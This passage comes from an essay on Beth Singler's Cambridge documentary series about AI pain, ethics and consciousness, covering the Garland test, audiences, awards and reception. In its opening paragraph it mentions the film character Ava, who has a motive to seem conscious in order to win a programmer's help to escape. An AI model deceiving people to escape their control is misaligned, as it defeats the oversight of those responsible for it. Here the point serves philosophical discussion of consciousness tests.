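Tim Crane, the philosopher who shared the stage with Shanahan, objected that both tests show only whether we can be fooled. If Ava convinced every judge, we would learn that her face, voice and conversation are enough to convince people. But the judge sees only behaviour, and a machine built to be convincing might behave just like a conscious one without having any experience. Ava also needs the programmer's help to escape, so she has a reason to seem conscious to him whether or not she is.

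The test could also fail a machine that is conscious. Shanahan showed the audience part of a scene cut from *Ex Machina*, which reveals that Ava experiences the world in a completely alien way. He used it to suggest that conscious AIs might be "conscious exotica", very unlike us. A judge might feel nothing in the presence of such a machine and fail it. Verdicts could also change over time. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher, suggests that public attitudes to artificial consciousness may shift quickly as people's dealings with AI become more complex and intimate. A machine that failed the Garland test one year might pass it unchanged five years later because its judges had grown up with chatbots.

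Someone in the audience pointed out that we can't confirm that other people are conscious either. CSER's notice includes the related question of how we know that we ourselves are conscious. But each of us has our own experience to go on, and other people have the same kind of brain and body and came into the world the same way, so it would be very strange if only one of us were conscious. The inference is weaker when there are fewer similarities, and a machine that talks like a person may share little with us except the talk, which it may have learned from us.

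Crane did accept that artificial consciousness is possible in principle. He called this "a boring answer", because it would mean building a human being, which AI researchers aren't doing and, he thought, shouldn't do. His answer has the same limitation as Halina's argument about pain. We know from humans that some physical systems are conscious, but not which others are.

Shanahan's wider work gives a reason to take the Garland test more seriously than Crane did. In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, a summary of his research, Shanahan follows Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings and advises asking about the words we use instead of what consciousness *is*. On this approach, how people come to speak of a machine after long acquaintance could be a large part of what there is to find out. One of the film's speakers has therefore elsewhere avoided its opening question. The 2025 paper starts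 from the opposite position, that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, which social or linguistic consensus doesn't determine. That seems right at least for suffering, since a machine in pain would be in pain even if everybody had agreed to say that it wasn't.

Researchers have not agreed on a better test. The philosopher Tom McClelland argues that we have no reliable way to test a machine for consciousness, according to Hayadan's *We may never know if artificial intelligence is conscious, says Cambridge philosopher*. He warns that companies could use this uncertainty for hype. Nobody could refute a firm's hint that its chatbot might be conscious.

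Another of the film's questions is whether machines that "think like us" should be free. Thinking may be the wrong test, since Shanahan said at the Cambridge event that superintelligence doesn't require consciousness. A machine could reason better than we do and still feel nothing when it was switched off or ordered about. A conscious machine of very modest intelligence might have a stronger moral claim on us.

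The other question is what would happen if we merged our consciousness with machines. Singler talked about this in 2017, when she mentioned that Elon Musk's company Neuralink aimed to link the human brain to a machine interface. Someone with such an implant could tell us what it was like, and we would have the usual reasons to believe them. But they might not be able to tell whether the machine was sharing in the experience or only supplying information to it, as a hearing aid does.

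## How were the films used, and how were they received?

On the Radical AI podcast in 2020, a year after the last film came out, Singler said she had wanted to use the series to educate herself and to give people something other than "headlines about killer robots". She had noticed how little the public knew about AI. When trying to get funding, she told a story about a taxi driver who thought she meant artificial insemination when she said she worked in AI.

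The driver had no picture of AI at all. Singler thought other people had a misleading one, of something either terrifying or able to save us all. British newspapers encouraged the fear by illustrating stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator. She thought people should worry more about "invisible killer robots", her phrase for the computer systems that already make decisions about people's lives without their knowledge. She mentioned the use of AI in parole services, and systems that rely on biased data to make assumptions about people from their appearance.

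### How many people watched?

All the published viewing figures come from Singler and are for *Pain in the Machine*. Singler (2016) reported on her website that the film had 6,337 views on YouTube after ten days. Later that year she told the Faraday Institute that it had nearly 12,000. By September 2017 it had 17,000, according to Singler (2017).

The film gained more than 600 views a day at first, but only about 5,000 views over most of the following year, or fewer than 20 a day. The Hay Festival and a BBC interview both fell in that slower period, so neither can have added more than a few thousand views. The count includes repeat viewings and people who stopped after a minute, but not people who saw the film in a hall or classroom.

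Written accounts give no later figure for the first film and none for the sequels. Singler said on the 2020 podcast that the films hadn't "blown up massively virally", but that the people who had seen them were very positive.

### Talks, festivals and classrooms

Singler used the first film to start discussions. By May 2017 she was showing it in schools and at public talks, and the University of Cambridge said that good feedback had led to the decision to make three more films. That month she showed the first film at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, which had chosen her as one of 30 thinkers to watch for its thirtieth anniversary. She also spoke there, on a Starlight Stage she calls "packed and wondrous" in *Interview with Beth on BBC Click*. Spencer Kelly interviewed her at the festival about pain and robots for *BBC Click*, the BBC's technology programme.

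More broadcasts followed in November 2017. According to her list of events, Singler discussed the film on *Start the Week*, a BBC radio programme, alongside experts on medical history, medicine and the science of swearing. Such programmes could reach people who would never look for a university film about robots, although listeners who heard Singler discuss the film may not have gone on to watch it.

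The sequels had launch evenings in Cambridge with a screening, a panel and drinks. The panel at the launch of *Good in the Machine* in July 2018 included Stephen Cave, executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; Charlotte Stix, who worked there on AI policy; and Christopher Markou, who had a doctorate in AI and the law or was working on one, according to the filmmakers' notice on Cambridge Network. All three were well qualified to discuss the film's subject, but Cave and Stix came from the centre, which had helped to fund the series and where Singler was an associate fellow, so their discussion was not an independent test of the film.

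*Ghost in the Machine* launched with CSER in March 2019 as part of the Cambridge Science Festival. The screening accompanied Ground Zero Earth, an exhibition in which five artists responded to the centre's work on threats to human survival. It was an odd setting for a series meant to offer an alternative to frightening stories, although the film's questions are about consciousness.

*Good in the Machine* travelled furthest of the films. The Philip K. Dick Science Fiction Film Festival showed it in a documentary programme in California two days after the *Ghost* launch, according to File 770's *2019 Philip K. Dick Science Fiction Film Festival Goes Bi-Coastal*. Later that year it was an entry in SCINEMA, an Australian festival that describes itself as the largest science film festival in the southern hemisphere. Australia's Science Channel published the film with a teaching resource so that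 teachers could use it without Singler present, though how many did so is unknown.

The Faraday Institute offered its 2016 podcast interview about *Pain in the Machine* as a resource for churches. The interview contains very little theology, so a church group would have to supply the religious questions itself. Singler mentions a theological workshop and humanity's place in the "wider cosmology", but she and the interviewer mostly discuss how people respond to machines and whether we should build machines that feel pain.

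Many of these audiences were unlike the taxi driver, since someone who books a ticket for an evening on AI ethics probably knows what AI stands for. The makers aimed *Good in the Machine* at a "tech-savvy" public, though the Faraday Institute's page classes the film as "Introductory". The school talks were probably a better way to reach people with no interest in AI, since pupils don't usually choose what they watch in class.

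### What did the AHRC award reward?

*Pain in the Machine* won Best Research Film of the Year at the Arts and Humanities Research Council's Research in Film Awards in November 2017. The filmmakers announced the win in Cambridge Network's *Little Dragon Films wins 'Best Research Film of the Year'*, and Cambridge's Department of Pharmacology reported it in January 2018. The research council gave the award, though the ceremony took place at the London home of BAFTA, the British film academy.

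The AHRC had set up the competition in 2015 for films of up to 30 minutes. Screenworks' *AHRC Research in Film Awards* (2017) explains that entries from researchers had to have a link to arts and humanities research. That year there were five categories, as Bournemouth University (2017) set out in its call for entries:

- Best Research Film of the Year
- Best Doctoral or Early Career Film
- the Innovation Award
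- the International Development Award
- the Inspiration Award, for members of the public

Singler's film came out of a scheme for early-career researchers, but it won Best Research Film, which the Refugee Studies Centre at Oxford calls the top award. The Centre's own film won it in 2020.

The competition attracted hundreds of films, and each category winner received £2,000 towards future filmmaking. The Open University's *OU student wins Research in Film Award 2017*, about the winner of the early-career category, gives the same figures. That total covers the whole competition, so it doesn't show how many films *Pain in the Machine* beat.

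Jan Dalley, arts editor of the *Financial Times*, chaired the judges. The others whom Bournemouth and Singler name were:

- Richard Davidson-Houston, who ran Channel 4's online service All 4
- Andrew Chitty, the AHRC's Creative Economy Champion
- the film critic Antonia Quirke
- Matthew Reisz of *Times Higher Education*
- Lindsay Mackie, co-founder of Film Club

The judges looked for creative storytelling that showed how arts and humanities research matters to people's lives. The stories could be "either factual or fictional", so a film didn't have to make any factual claims to win. None of the named judges was there as an expert on AI or pain. The award is good evidence that people who knew about film and journalism found *Pain in the Machine* well made and engaging, but not that the film was right about whether a robot could feel pain.

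In June 2018 the AHRC sponsored a panel at the Cheltenham Science Festival to celebrate the film's win. After a screening, Singler was to discuss the film with Barry Smith of the University of London and Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who later appeared in *Ghost in the Machine*.

### What did the press and viewers make of them?

Press coverage of the first film was mostly descriptive. Motherboard's *Why Robots Need to Feel Pain*, published the week the film was released, is largely summary and quotations from the experts. Its only real judgment is that the film provides "an interesting glimpse" of efforts to reproduce the hardware of pain in robots. The headline also goes further than the film, whose question is whether robots should feel pain at all.

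A year later, the news site The Conversation devoted an episode of its podcast, *Anthill 19*, to pain. Singler discussed whether it is right to inflict pain on something you have created, and Conor McGinn, who designs robots for the care industry, explained how far away the technology was. The pairing was useful because the moral question can sound urgent if nobody mentions that robots that can feel pain don't exist. The podcast's introduction mentions the film but doesn't assess it.

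The four films seem to have received no critical reviews or published scholarly studies. The nearest thing to an independent response is the *Impakter* article *Should Robots Be Built to Feel Pain?* (Forthomme, 2019). Claude Forthomme, an economist who had worked for the United Nations, found the question of "pain in the machine" in *Turned On*, a book about sex robots by the computer scientist Kate Devlin.

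Forthomme, an educated viewer with no background in AI, says that the film "certainly got me thinking", and she doubts that robot vacuum cleaners or carers need to feel real pain. Singler wanted viewers to form their own arguments in this way. Forthomme's response may not be typical, though, because people who found the film dull were unlikely to write an article about it.

The makers did try to hear from other viewers. Forthomme was one of those who filled in a survey linked from the first film's YouTube page, and Singler advertised another with *Friend in the Machine*. In the 2016 Faraday Institute interview, Singler said that the first survey asked for:

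- basic demographic information
- whether viewers felt the film had educated them, or told them anything new
- comments, including what they liked or disliked and what the film should have considered

She said that responses were coming in but that she would like more. No results from either survey seem to have been published.

Even with results, the survey would have been a weak test of whether the film taught people anything. Viewers who answer a questionnaire are likely to be the more interested ones, and they can feel educated without having learned anything. Testing viewers' knowledge of AI before and after the film would have been better. The comments could still have been valuable for showing what viewers wanted to talk about afterwards.

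### Are humanlike robots a distraction?

Singler's own remarks suggest a serious objection to the series. She told the University in 2017 that science fiction relies on conflict and "binaries of utopia or dystopia", leaving out the complexities in between. Yet the films' format included clips from science fiction, and three of the four films are about familiar science fiction subjects: machines that might suffer, be our friends or become conscious. The software she worried about in 2020 does none of these things, and a viewer could spend an hour with the series without learning that a computer might influence a parole decision.

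Singler acknowledged the problem on the Radical AI podcast, where she said that people who focus too much on the Terminator don't notice systems like these. She also mentioned academics who think that talk of robots' consciousness or rights distracts us from the responsibilities of the companies that use AI, and called this "a fair comment".

*Good in the Machine* is a partial exception. Its makers advertised it as the story of the current AI revolution and its effects on society, and one of its questions is how people can use AI ethically. Those subjects could include parole software, but none of the film's published descriptions mentions it.

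Forthomme's article slightly supports the objection. She moves from the vacuum cleaner to superhuman AI, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, military drones and sex robots, and refers readers to another *Impakter* article about whether to ban killer robots. She doesn't mention hidden systems that make decisions about ordinary people. However, she had other sources besides the film, and one viewer's response can't show what others took from it.

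Familiar images may still attract people who would never watch a film about parole software. Singler points out that a wide audience often first hears about a technology through science fiction, which is also how she became interested in AI. Motherboard's article opens with the burning android from *The Simpsons*, which appears in the film, and only later gets to the neuroscientist and the philosopher. The clip gave the journalist an easy way to introduce a difficult subject. But Motherboard's readers were probably interested in technology already, so the article is only weak evidence that the clips attracted anyone new.

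Singler also answers the charge of inconsistency. She enjoys stories about robot wars and compares them to a fairground ride, which is frightening until you get off. She objects to news reports that present an imaginary machine as a real one, which she calls "terrible and disingenuous". Nobody mistakes *The Simpsons* for a news report, and experts in a documentary can explain how a clip differs from reality.

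That argument justifies the clips better than the choice of subjects, for which Singler has a different argument. She wanted *Ghost in the Machine* to bring out a history in which white Westerners asked whether the people they met in other places were conscious, and men asked whether women had the same consciousness as they did. If the film does so, the conscious robot is more than a way to attract viewers, because who counts as a person matters even if no machine is ever conscious. But a viewer could learn all of this and still know nothing about the software.

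It would be unfair, though, to judge all four films by a priority that Singler described only after she had finished them. In 2016 she talked about preparing for machines that might one day feel. In 2017 she also asked what people are for if AI takes over mental work they still want to do. She aimed from the beginning to start a conversation, and robots are a good way to start one. The survey comments, if anyone has kept them, might show whether that conversation ever included parole software.
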